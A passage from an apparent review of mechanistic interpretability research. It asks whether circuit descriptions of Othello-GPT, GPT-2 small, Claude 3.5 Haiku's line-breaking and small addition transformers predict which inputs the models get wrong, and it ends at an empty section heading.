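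The random-game network's errors are concentrated late in the game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability it gives to illegal moves across 1,000 games. This total rose as games went on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The top prediction can still be legal nearly every time, because the illegal probability may be spread over several squares. The rise fits the local-rules account, since late boards result from many overlapping flips, but it also fits most other accounts in which long games are harder.

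Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves in a game without knowing the rules. They measured how far the activations move from one turn to the next and found that this distance tends to shrink after an illegal move. A score based on this distance ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Re-expressing the activations with a sparse autoencoder raised this to about 75%, which is still much less precise than the predictions that editing allows.

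### Do different routes to a board lead to the same predictions?

Legal moves depend only on the board and whose turn it is, so two games that reach the same position should have the same legal continuations. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a test that requires no access to a network's activations.

They use a simplified version of Connect Four to show why checking the next move isn't enough. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet its next move is legal over 99% of the time because columns are rarely full. Only a test of longer continuations would reveal that the model doesn't track the board.

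Vafa and colleagues took pairs of Othello games that had reached the same board. They sampled 30 continuations from the network after one game and checked whether the network also accepted each continuation after the other game. A move counted as accepted if the network gave it a probability above 1%, and a single rejection meant failure. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1, and the network trained on championship games scored 0.00.

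The researchers also replaced some of the networks' moves with other legal ones during play. Without replacements, both networks played legal games. When each move had a 1% chance of being replaced, only 66% of the championship network's games stayed legal, and at a 10% chance, 5% did. At least 96% of the random-game network's games stayed legal, even when half the moves were replacements and even when the researchers always substituted the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

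At a 1% replacement rate, about 45% of 60-move games contain at least one replacement, so most of the championship games with even one probably went wrong. The test is somewhat harder for this network, because it learned from expert play and random replacements lead to positions that experts avoid. But that's exactly what makes them useful untested inputs. Anyone who had relied on its probe results, with about 91% of squares correct, would have badly overestimated how well it would do on them. (Even 91% per square means several wrong squares on a typical board.)

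### The true board or only the legal moves?

Different boards can have the same legal moves. Training a network only to predict the next move doesn't directly reward it for telling such boards apart, so it might group positions by their legal moves instead of by the board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by studying how networks learn new tasks.

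The researchers trained their own 12-layer transformer on random games, and its top predicted move was legal 99.9% of the time. They then gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 labeled examples. A network that relies on board states should extend each label to other games that reach the same board, and treat different boards independently. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and scored how well the network distinguished different boards, from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). It scored 0.625 on boards with different legal moves but only 0.458 on boards with the same legal moves.

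When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, the board it produced often had some discs wrong but exactly the right legal moves. Both results suggest that what these networks carry over to new tasks depends heavily on which moves are legal.

Other results in the same paper make the conclusion less clear. After further training to predict which player had more discs, the network that had already learned Othello was right 95.6% of the time, while one trained from scratch was right 75.4% of the time. Legal moves alone would be a poor guide to who is ahead, so the first network must have learned more about the board than which moves were legal. The label experiment also used only openings of up to ten moves.

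The difference between the two groupings matters less for predicting the next move in an untested position than for other uses of the network. Boards in the same legal-move group have the same right answer by definition. Confusing them now doesn't have to cause an error later either, because the full list of moves is still in the input on the next turn and the network can compute the position again. But if the network groups positions only by legal moves, we should expect it to do badly on questions about discs that don't affect those moves, even if it has never predicted an illegal move.

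### The same game in seven language models

All these results come from networks that learned only Othello, and most come from a single released set of weights. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, to predict the next move. They conclude that all seven learned to play the game and to represent the board layout.

Different models also learned very similar board features, so the internal board is less likely to be a quirk of one network. But this similarity doesn't show that a model uses those features to choose its moves. Before using the board inside Mistral or LLaMA-2 to predict the model's move in an untested position, we would need to know whether changing a disc on that internal board changes the predicted moves, as it does in Othello-GPT.

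## Language model circuits, 2022 to 2026: inputs designed to trigger a predicted error

Unlike a network trained only on Othello, a language model uses the same attention heads for many tasks, so researchers looking for a circuit usually pick one narrow task and search for the heads that matter for it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". GPT-2 small is an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads.

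GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. This comparison excludes all other words, and the right name's probability averaged only 49%. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the same model scored 79.7% on the task.

### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

Three steps are enough to solve the task: list the names, drop any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that carry out roughly these steps. They worked backward from the logits using *path patching*, which replaces one component's contribution to another chosen component while leaving its other contributions alone. Most of the work falls to three kinds of head:

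- *Duplicate-token heads* act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Some induction heads help with this.
- *Inhibition heads* act at the last word, "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up the information stored there, and change the queries of the name-mover heads so that these attend less to "John".
- *Name-mover heads* also act at "to". They raise the logit of whichever name they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary".

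The inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from sentences where one or both signals pointed to the wrong name. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" was roughly

$$\Delta \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}}$$

Here s_pos is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. The name signal s_name works the same way, but is 0 when it carries an unrelated name. Reversing both signals changed the actual difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

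The circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference when the researchers replaced everything outside it with average activations. But the list of heads is probably incomplete. Removing the main name-mover heads reduced the difference by only 5%, because other heads then performed the same function. A search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

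### Repeating the other name

If GPT-2 small identifies the recipient of a gift by suppressing the repeated name, "John", then repeating the recipient's name, "Mary", as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something to Mary. As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about John instead.

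| Inserted sentence | Average logit difference | Model prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Mentions John again | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Mentions Mary again | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence doesn't cause the errors just by making the prompt longer. Adding another "Mary" or "John" also made that name less likely, which counts against the simple alternative explanation that the model favors names that appear more often in the prompt.

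The prediction got the direction of the effect right but not its size. The model still preferred the right name in about 77% of cases. Taken literally, the three steps remove both names, so you might expect the model to do no better than guessing between them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. They also noticed that the inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which their analysis of ordinary prompts hadn't covered.

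### Why the model succeeds where the three steps fail

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked into why GPT-2 small usually gets these prompts right. They generated 200 prompts of each kind, with "Mary" appearing once, twice or three times and "John" always appearing twice. They then ran both the full model and the published circuit, with everything else ablated. These are the average logit differences:

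| Times "Mary" appears | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | (none added) |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

A difference of 2.12 gives "Mary" a probability of about 89% if we compare only the two names. Surprisingly, the published circuit did even better than the full model on prompts that the circuit's algorithm can't solve.

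The cause was how the researchers isolated the circuit. In ordinary prompts, only "John" appears twice, so the published circuit includes a connection from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from the other words. Isolating the circuit removes every connection that the published circuit leaves out. When "Mary" also appears twice, the isolated circuit can't detect the second "Mary", so it suppresses "John" and gets the right answer. This happens only in the isolated circuit. Nainani and colleagues call it *S2 hacking*, where S2 stands for the second mention of the subject.

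In the full model, some heads respond to both repeated names. One inhibition head attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", which explains why the model does worse. Two other inhibition heads still attend mostly to the second "John", which seems to be why the model usually succeeds. When Nainani and colleagues restored the connections from the repeated "Mary", without adding any heads, the circuit's performance fell to a little below the full model's.

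The three-step description of the circuit implied that the model would fail, while the same circuit run in isolation implied near-perfect success, and both predictions were wrong. The model got worse with each extra "Mary", as suppression of repeated names suggests, but it was still right more often than wrong. Predicting its accuracy would have required knowing how each inhibition head divides its attention when two names repeat, which no ordinary prompt shows.

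Both the full model and the extended circuit also do better when "Mary" comes first. Nainani and colleagues traced this to a previous-token head that attends mostly to whichever name appeared first. Someone trying to predict which of these prompts fail could start with that head.

### A circuit for later years

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how the same model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. If p_y is the probability of the ending y, and Y is the last two digits of the start year, they measured success by

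$$\sum_{y > Y} p_y - \sum_{y \le Y} p_y$$

This runs from −1, when all the probability is on impossible years, to 1. GPT-2 small scored 0.817 on average.

Seven attention heads in the middle layers attend to the start year and carry its last two digits to the end of the sentence. MLP layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) then raise the logits of all larger numbers, while layer 11 favors roughly the next 50 years. Layer 8 works mostly by influencing the layers after it. Each neuron that Hanna and colleagues examined raises the logits of some years and lowers those of others, and only their combined output makes the comparison.

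The researchers then checked whether the same circuit produced the answers to other prompts. The table uses 32 as an example, but they varied the last two digits.

| Prompt | What GPT-2 small favored | Did it use the circuit? |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | larger numbers | yes (98.8% of performance recovered) |
| "The price of that [luxury good] ranges from $1732 to $17" | larger numbers | yes (88.9%) |
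| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | larger numbers | partly (67.8%) |
| "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" | larger numbers, wrongly | yes |
| "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7" | larger numbers, wrongly | yes |
| "1732 is smaller than 17" | 32 again, wrongly | no |

The percentages come from running the model with everything outside the original circuit ablated. For the list of numbers, adding one MLP layer and two heads raised the recovered share to 90.3%.

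The errors on years BC and on wars that ended before they started are what we would expect if the circuit ran on these prompts. Its heads carry over the digits, its MLP layers make larger numbers more likely, and nothing in the description reverses the comparison. However, Hanna and colleagues present these errors as observations, not as predictions made in advance. A model that had only learned that the second year in a sentence is usually later would make the same errors, so the wrong answers alone don't favor the circuit account, though the finding that the same components produced them is better evidence for it.

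The last prompt in the table is a more serious problem for prediction. The circuit could have solved it, but GPT-2 small used a different set of heads and MLP layers and repeated the number. The researchers had a good description of how the circuit works but no rule for when the model uses it. Someone who relied on the circuit would have correctly predicted the errors about wars but wrongly predicted success on "1732 is smaller than 17".

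### Ordinary inputs that the circuits get wrong

Circuits can also fail on ordinary prompts. Researchers usually report how well a circuit matches its model on average, which can hide large failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched ordinary prompts for the ones where circuits matched their models worst. It tested the name and year circuits, along with one that a four-layer model uses to complete documentation for Python functions.

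They replaced the activations outside each circuit with activations from another prompt of the same type. For each of a million pairs of prompts, they then measured how far the circuit's output probabilities C(y) were from the full model's, M(y):

$$D(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_y M(y) \log \frac{M(y)}{C(y)}$$

This measure is 0 when the circuit and the model agree exactly, and it grows large when the circuit gives very little probability to a token that is likely under the model. In one version of the test, the two prompts matched in irrelevant details, such as the place and the object given. A harsher version allowed these details to differ.

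| Circuit | Average, matched | Worst, matched | Average, unmatched | Worst, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later years | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |
| Name completion | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |

In one of the prompts where the circuit matched the full model worst, Alicia and Steven have fun at a hospital, and the text ends with "Steven gave a kiss to". The full model's top answer is "Alicia", but the circuit's is "Steven". The three-step algorithm still applies to this prompt. In the harsher version, the circuit often ranked "them" above both names.

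Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that the harsher version of the test is fair because the published explanation doesn't depend on the place or the object, so changing them shouldn't matter. But this version also feeds a lot of contradictory information into the rest of the model, which could produce disagreement even if the circuit were a good description of how the model chooses between names. The matched results therefore count more against the name circuit, although they also come from a deliberate search for the worst cases, and the typical disagreement was much smaller.

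The researchers suspected that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit, because kisses and necklaces appear in many of the worst cases. The evidence for this is weak, since their prompts used only eight objects and a basketball appears in four of the ten worst unmatched cases.

The year circuit performed much better. Its worst unmatched cases combined a late start year, such as 1694, with activations from a prompt about a year ending in 01. Few endings are possible after 94 and nearly all are possible after 01, so these cases were predictable, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point out. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit and the full model had the same top answer.

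### Repairing one task with another task's circuit

A circuit would be more useful for prediction if its parts did the same job in other tasks. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested this in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model. They first found the name circuit there too. They then gave GPT-2 Medium descriptions of three colored objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked "What color is the pencil?" Each prompt began with one worked example.

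The model always named one of the three colors, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. Of the 32 most important heads in the name circuit, 25 were also among the most important heads for the color task. In both tasks, mover heads copy a word from earlier in the prompt. The tasks differ mainly in how these heads find the word. In the name task, inhibition heads steer them away from the wrong word, while in the color task, *content-gatherer heads* collect information from the question about which object to look for.

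Merullo and colleagues tested the role of the content-gatherer heads by predicting how accurate the model would be if those heads could not attend to the question. If the heads supply all the information about which object the question asks about, the model should choose at random among three colors and be right about 33% of the time. The measured accuracy was 35%. Blocking three randomly chosen heads in the same way left accuracy at 49.9%.

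The inhibition heads were active in the color task but spread their attention over all the colors, so they didn't help. The name circuit suggested a repair: make them attend to the two wrong colors, and the mover heads should then ignore those colors. A *negative mover head*, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, was mostly inactive and could be given the same targets. The researchers set the attention of three inhibition heads and this negative mover head by hand:

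| Heads adjusted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

Adjusting all four heads introduced no new errors. The adjustment isn't a practical repair, because someone must already know the right answer to identify which colors are wrong. The success of adjusting the negative mover head is unsurprising, since making it attend to the wrong answers directly lowers their logits.

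The inhibition result is better evidence because these heads should work through other heads, whose response could also be checked. The name circuit implied that the mover heads would attend less to the wrong colors and contribute more to the right one. Their average attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7 percentage points, and their contribution to the logits roughly tripled. As with the Othello edits, this confirms how later parts of the network respond to a state that the researchers set by hand, but it doesn't show which color questions the unmodified model will get wrong.

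### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line

Researchers have since used designed inputs to study commercial models. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to start a new line in text with a fixed maximum width. Such text is common in emails, source code and court rulings.

People can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only tokens, which aren't labeled with their lengths. It also has to infer the maximum width from earlier lines. In the main example, the width is 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the sentence were about tin, the line would reach only 46 characters and the word would fit.

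Gurnee and colleagues describe the mechanism in four steps:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters in the current line.
2. At each newline, similar heads measure the line that has just ended, which gives an estimate of the width.
3. *Boundary heads* compare the two numbers to estimate how many characters remain.
4. Later layers compare this estimate with the length of the likely next word and raise the logit of a newline if the word won't fit.

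The counting heads start from token lengths, which the model's token vectors already contain. Each head roughly multiplies the number of tokens since the last newline by an average length of about four characters, then adjusts for unusually long or short tokens. The heads attend to the newline early in the line and gradually shift their attention to the tokens after it. Different heads cover different parts of the line, and the sum of their outputs is a better estimate than any single head gives.

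### A count stored on a curve

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A straight line, with larger counts further out, would be the simplest way to store a count, and a probe that assumes one still explains 98.5% of the variance in the count.

The curve can keep neighboring counts distinct while all the vectors stay about the same length. On a straight line, 150 counts would either need very long vectors or lie too close together to tell apart.

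It also makes comparison easier. Attention scores come from dot products, and multiplying a count by a width just gives a bigger number when either is bigger. It doesn't show whether they are close. Now suppose, as a simplification, that the count i and the width k are points on a circle at angles θ_i and θ_k, and that a head rotates the count by an angle φ before taking the dot product. The score is then

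$$\cos(\theta_i + \varphi - \theta_k)$$

In this simplified picture, the head attends most strongly to the newline when the width exceeds the count by a fixed amount, so that the line is nearly full. The actual curve is more complicated, but the boundary heads do something similar. Before a boundary head's matrices act on them, the vectors for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the similarity is close to 1 for widths slightly larger than the count. Another head from the same layer showed almost no such structure.

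A single boundary head can't distinguish every distance from the end of the line. For example, one head produces similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. After finding the first boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that there had to be others, and they found several with different offsets.

To test whether the model uses the curve, they replaced the information about the current count with the average for a different count c:

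$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Here, a is the original activation and μ_c is the average activation at count c. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether the model started a new line. Removing those dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a newline. These interventions show that the count affects line breaks, but testing the mechanism on an input required text that would make the model miscount.

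### Strings that disturb the count

In a wider range of text, Gurnee and colleagues noticed that counting heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one sometimes attend to the string "@@" instead. This string appears in git diffs, which list changes to files, and it marks off information about the location of a change. The text after it may be a better place to start counting.

This suggested that "@@" might disturb the count in ordinary prose, where it has no such meaning. In the original aluminum prompt, the model gave a newline a probability of 0.79. The researchers then inserted "@@" without changing the length of the lines. As predicted, the heads attended to "@@" as well as to the earlier newline, and the insertion disrupted the newline prediction.

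Any strange string might have had this effect, so the researchers also inserted 180 different two-character strings in the same positions, half of them a single character repeated. Most had only a moderate effect, and a newline usually remained the top prediction. Repeated characters weren't clearly more disruptive than mixed ones. A few strings substantially disrupted the prediction, most of them related to code or used as separators, such as ">>" and "}}". Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to disrupt the newline prediction more.

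The researchers had a reason to choose "@@" before they tested it, which makes this stronger evidence of prediction than if they had picked the most disruptive string from a list of 180. But they predicted only the direction of the change in probability. Even the direction isn't obvious from the attention pattern alone, because starting a count too late can have opposite effects. Undercounting the current line makes the next word seem more likely to fit, while undercounting an earlier line makes the width seem smaller and the next word less likely to fit. Predicting the new probability would have required working out the effect on both estimates.

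A competing explanation is that code symbols lead the model to predict code, which has different rules for line breaks. This would also explain why other code strings were disruptive. The correlation with attention is some evidence against this explanation, but a string that suggests code might both draw the heads' attention and lead the model to predict code.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model which of two pieces of text was shorter, and inserting "@@" changed its answer. Changing the order of the options made no difference. When the text after "@@" was longer than the alternative, the model chose the alternative as shorter. We would expect this if the model starts measuring at "@@", and it's harder to explain by expectations about line breaks in code.

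### Which lines the account covers

Gurnee and colleagues don't explain how the model combines earlier lines of different lengths into one estimate of the width, or how it handles several plausible next words of different lengths. On real text, a simple rule based on the characters remaining and the next word's length separated line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of the remaining error came from the model's uncertainty about the next word, which an account of counting alone could not remove.

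Other models may not share this behavior. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compared several open models and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts newlines.

The shape of the curve may also predict behavior on longer lines poorly. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an idealized helix to the character counts in the model it studied. The helix explained 69% of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but 18% when the range extended to 300. Training the model to match the helix raised these figures to 93% and 34%. Training it directly on line breaking produced a worse fit but better line breaks, with an average error of 4.6 characters instead of 7.3. The helix therefore leaves out something that matters for the task, even at the lengths where it fits well.

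## Small models trained on addition: a failure predicted before it was observed

In the language-model experiments, designed inputs usually shifted a probability in the expected direction, but nobody could predict by how much. Addition allows more exact predictions. Researchers can use a description of how a network adds to predict which sums it will get wrong, and even which wrong digit it will output.

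Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads to add five-digit numbers, using about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums. Each digit is a separate token. The network has to output its six-digit answer starting with the leftmost digit, whereas people usually start with the units because carries move from right to left.

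Quirke and Barez divided addition into smaller tasks. Three of them involve a single column:

- *Base Add* adds the two digits and keeps only the last digit of the result, so 7 + 5 gives 2.
- *Make Carry* checks whether the digits sum to 10 or more.
- *Make Sum 9* checks whether they sum to exactly 9.

Columns that sum to 9 need their own task because they don't produce a carry themselves but pass on any carry that reaches them. A carry that passes through one or more such columns is a *carry cascade*. (Quirke and Barez use "cascade" only when there are at least two.)

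### Three heads that read three columns

Once the network has received the whole question, its heads attend to pairs of digits, moving one column to the right with each digit of the answer. At any step, the three heads read three neighboring columns:

| Head | Column it reads | What it computes | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | the column of the answer digit | Base Add | 10 |
| Second | one column to the right | a carry, a 9 or neither | 3 |
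| First | two columns to the right | a carry or no carry | 2 |

The MLP layer combines the results. There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez think the layer has memorized the right digit for each, though they didn't test this. Ablations support their account of the third head. Removing it raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7 (an appendix gives 4.7), while removing either of the others raised it to 0.08 at most. The network seems to compute the first two digits of the answer somewhat differently, but they didn't work out how.

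Let s_i be the sum of the two digits in column i, counting the units as column 0. According to the published pseudocode, the network's answer digit is

$$d_i = (s_i + c_i) \bmod 10$$

where c_i is 1 if s_{i−1} ≥ 10, or if s_{i−1} = 9 and s_{i−2} ≥ 10. Otherwise c_i is 0.

This works for 45 + 55. The hundreds column is empty, the tens sum to 9 and the units sum to 10. The second head detects the 9, the first head detects the carry from the units, and the network outputs 1 for the hundreds digit. The other two digits are 0, so the answer is 100.

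For 445 + 555, the carry has to pass through two 9s:

| Column | Column sum | Next two sums to the right | Carry added | Output | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | 9, 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9, 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 10 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The carry starts in the units, three columns away from the thousands digit, and no attention head reads that far. The rule therefore implies that the network will answer 0 instead of 1000. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) reports a similar but shorter limit in pretrained language models.

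### Which came first, the prediction or the failure?

The rest of Quirke and Barez's paper suggests that they saw the failure before they explained it, although their introduction says that analysis predicted a rare case with high loss and experiments then confirmed it. They first sorted the training sums by the tasks they require and plotted the loss for each group, which was low for sums like 45 + 55 and high for sums like 445 + 555. They then worked out what the attention heads do, and present the algorithm as an explanation of the failure.

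In an earlier research hackathon report, *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition*, Quirke (2023) listed essentially the same tasks before running any experiments. Quirke treated columns that sum to 9 as a separate, rarer problem and estimated that handling them would add about 5 percentage points to the accuracy of most digits. But Quirke expected the network to learn this task eventually and didn't predict that it would fail on long cascades.

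The researchers knew where to look from analyzing addition, but the published record doesn't show that anyone used the network's mechanism to predict the failure in advance. Someone who knew only what the three heads compute could have predicted it. Quirke and Barez already knew about the failure when they described the heads, though, so it's hard to tell how much that knowledge influenced their description.

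The published losses are also less clear than the claim. The average final loss for five-digit sums was 0.009. It was 0.021 for sums that need only Base Add, 0.001 for those that also need a carry, and below 0.001 for those where a carry passes through a 9. The group expected to be hardest therefore had the lowest loss. Quirke and Barez call these averages "not very informative" because the groups differ so much in size. They give no separate figure for long cascades. Their evidence is that the loss curves for sums where a carry passes through a 9 are much noisier than the others.

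A later rerun of the one-layer network gives a better number. It made 12,621 errors in a million sums, or 1.26%. We can compare this with what the rule implies. Two random digits sum to 10 or more with probability 0.45 and to exactly 9 with probability 0.1. In a five-digit sum, there are three places where a carry can start and then pass through two 9s, so the rule should fail on

$$3 \times 0.45 \times 0.1^2 = 1.35\%$$

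of random sums. This is very close to the measured rate if the test sums were random, but the agreement would be a coincidence if the test set contained extra cascades. Neither paper makes this calculation, so it's a check made afterwards, not a successful forecast.

The pseudocode matches the network's exact wrong answers less well. The follow-up paper reports that the one-layer network answers 555 + 446 with 0901, whereas the pseudocode gives 0001. A simpler rule that checks only whether the next column produces a carry by itself would give 0901, but it would also get 45 + 55 wrong and fail on about 17% of random sums. The pseudocode therefore describes the network's overall accuracy much better than the simpler rule does, but it may not predict which digits go wrong in a particular cascade.

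### A carry with three values

In that follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) tried to fix the failure. Quirke and Barez had already added extra cascades to the training data, and adding more sped up training without reducing the loss. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the network had seen too few cascades.

Adding attention heads didn't help either. Three heads attended to three columns, but a fourth head didn't extend the network's reach to a fourth column. In the original work, two heads of a four-head network attended to the same columns, apparently sharing one task. The smallest change that significantly reduced the loss was using two layers with three heads each.

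The 2026 version of the paper describes an algorithm that Quirke and colleagues derived by studying the accurate networks. It gives each column one of three carry values:

$$ST_n = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the digits sum to 8 or less} \\ 1 & \text{if they sum to 10 or more} \\ U & \text{if they sum to 9} \end{cases}$$

U stands for uncertain, because a column that sums to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one. The units column can't receive a carry, so a 9 there counts as 0. A second function combines the values of a higher column and a lower one. It keeps the higher column's value, 0 or 1, unless that value is U, in which case it uses the lower column's value.

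For 445 + 555, the hundreds and tens columns are both U and the units column is 1. From left to right, U combined with U is still U, and U combined with 1 is 1. A carry therefore reaches the thousands, and the first digit of the answer is 1. The procedure works for a cascade of any length, and it suits a network that reads and writes the highest digits first. The algorithm made no errors in a million additions when run as ordinary code.

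The networks don't follow this scheme exactly. The published algorithm resolves all uncertainty by the equals sign, but in the networks studied most closely, the final carry became readable only when the network was about to output the digit that needed it. This delay was two tokens for five- and six-digit sums and three tokens for eight-digit sums.

### The same circuit in 27 models

Quirke and colleagues trained 46 models, of which 16 only add, 7 only subtract and 23 do both. All but one had two to four layers. They enriched about 60% of the training data with difficult cases, mostly cascades. In tests on a million questions, 29 models made fewer than ten errors per million, counting addition and subtraction separately; two of the mixed models exceed ten if the counts are combined. The two-layer models for five-digit addition made no errors, compared with 12,621 for the one-layer version.

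They then searched each model for *nodes* (attention heads or MLP layers at particular token positions) that could perform each step of the algorithm. A node had to attend to the right digits, come after the nodes whose results it needed, and have the expected effect when ablated. The search found every required step, in a valid order, in all 27 accurate models that add or do both. Different models used different heads for the same step. Someone could therefore use the algorithm to predict a new model's answers if it came from this family, but would have to examine the model to predict the effect of removing a particular head.

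A search for the parts an algorithm needs may find them even if the network works somewhat differently from that algorithm, so Quirke and colleagues also patched activations in four of the models. When a patch changed only whether the decisive carry was present, the affected answer digit changed and the others did not. Control patches that left the carry unchanged did not have this effect.

They also tested whether the nodes they had found were enough on their own. In a five-digit addition model, they kept 48 of 152 nodes and replaced the outputs of the rest with averages. The model retained 94% of its original accuracy, compared with 0% for random sets of 48 nodes. That comparison is easy to pass, because a random third of the nodes will nearly always leave out something essential. The 94% figure is more informative, but it depends on the replacement values. It fell to 62% when the researchers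 used outputs from other sums instead of averages.

The results for subtraction were weaker. The algorithm treats borrowing much like carrying, with U for columns where the two digits are equal. But in the models that do both, the nodes found by the search kept much less of the accuracy on subtraction:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction, positive answer | Subtraction, negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
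| 6 digits | 0.89 | about 0.5 | about 0.37 |
| 8 digits | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.66 |

The search had missed heads in the last layer that deliver the borrow. In the six-digit model, several of these heads do the same job, so removing any one of them has almost no effect, and a search that ablates one node at a time will miss them. Restoring about ten such nodes brought subtraction back to at least 0.94. Similarly, in GPT-2 small's name circuit, other heads take over when researchers remove the main ones. Each of these tests used only one trained network per size.

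The algorithm is less useful when a model is only nearly perfect. The 14-digit addition model made 199 errors per million, but the algorithm is exact and therefore predicts none. Predicting those errors would require knowing where the model departs from the algorithm.

### Kruthoff's models and the added one

*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) found a related division of labor in two-layer models trained on three-digit sums. Most of these models output all the answer digits at once, so they don't face the same left-to-right problem. The first layer adds each column and separates sums of 10 or more from smaller ones, with 9 as a special case. In the second layer, a *decision head* brings in information from the column to the right, and the final MLP layer adds the carried one.

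This account implies particular errors. Without the final MLP layer, a digit that needs a carry should come out exactly one too low. Without the decision head, the model should no longer know which digits need the extra one. Kruthoff ablated each part in six models and reports these averages for the tens and hundreds digits:

| Part removed | Digits that need a carry | Digits that don't |
|---|---|---|
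| Final MLP layer | 0–14% right, the rest one too low | 89–99% right |
| Decision head | 100% right | 31–58% right, the rest one too high |

These are much more specific than a general drop in accuracy, although they concern damaged networks and not new inputs.

Kruthoff's results also help separate the effect of a second layer from the effect of extra cascades in training. His three-digit sums all came to less than 1,000, so none had a carry passing through two 9s. His four-digit sums did include such cases, and a two-layer model learned them perfectly, though he did not report adding extra cascades to its training data. His one-layer models never became perfect even on three digits, and they never grouped sums by whether a digit needed a carry. Quirke and Barez's one-layer network handled ordinary carries well, so the limits of a one-layer network seem to depend on its design and training.

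The two-layer account correctly describes how a model adds and carries in the columns it was trained on, but that is no reason to expect the model to do the same in columns it has never used. Kruthoff trained models on three-digit sums, with room in the input for six digits, and they got only 10–15% of six-digit sums right. In a model he examined in detail, most of the right attention patterns for the extra columns were present halfway through training but then deteriorated. Adding 100 six-digit sums to about 150,000 three-digit ones raised the accuracy on six digits to 93%.

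The idea of adding a few long examples came from Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*. They also trained models on sums of up to five digits and tested them on 20-digit sums. One model got 57% of these right. Nearly all its errors were on sums with at least three carries, including two in a row, and the wrong digits were mostly at the start of the answer. This resembles the one-layer network's failure, but two carries in a row need not form a cascade, since both columns may sum to 10 or more by themselves. Jelassi and colleagues also didn't examine how the model computed its answers.

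## How pretrained language models add, and which errors each account implies

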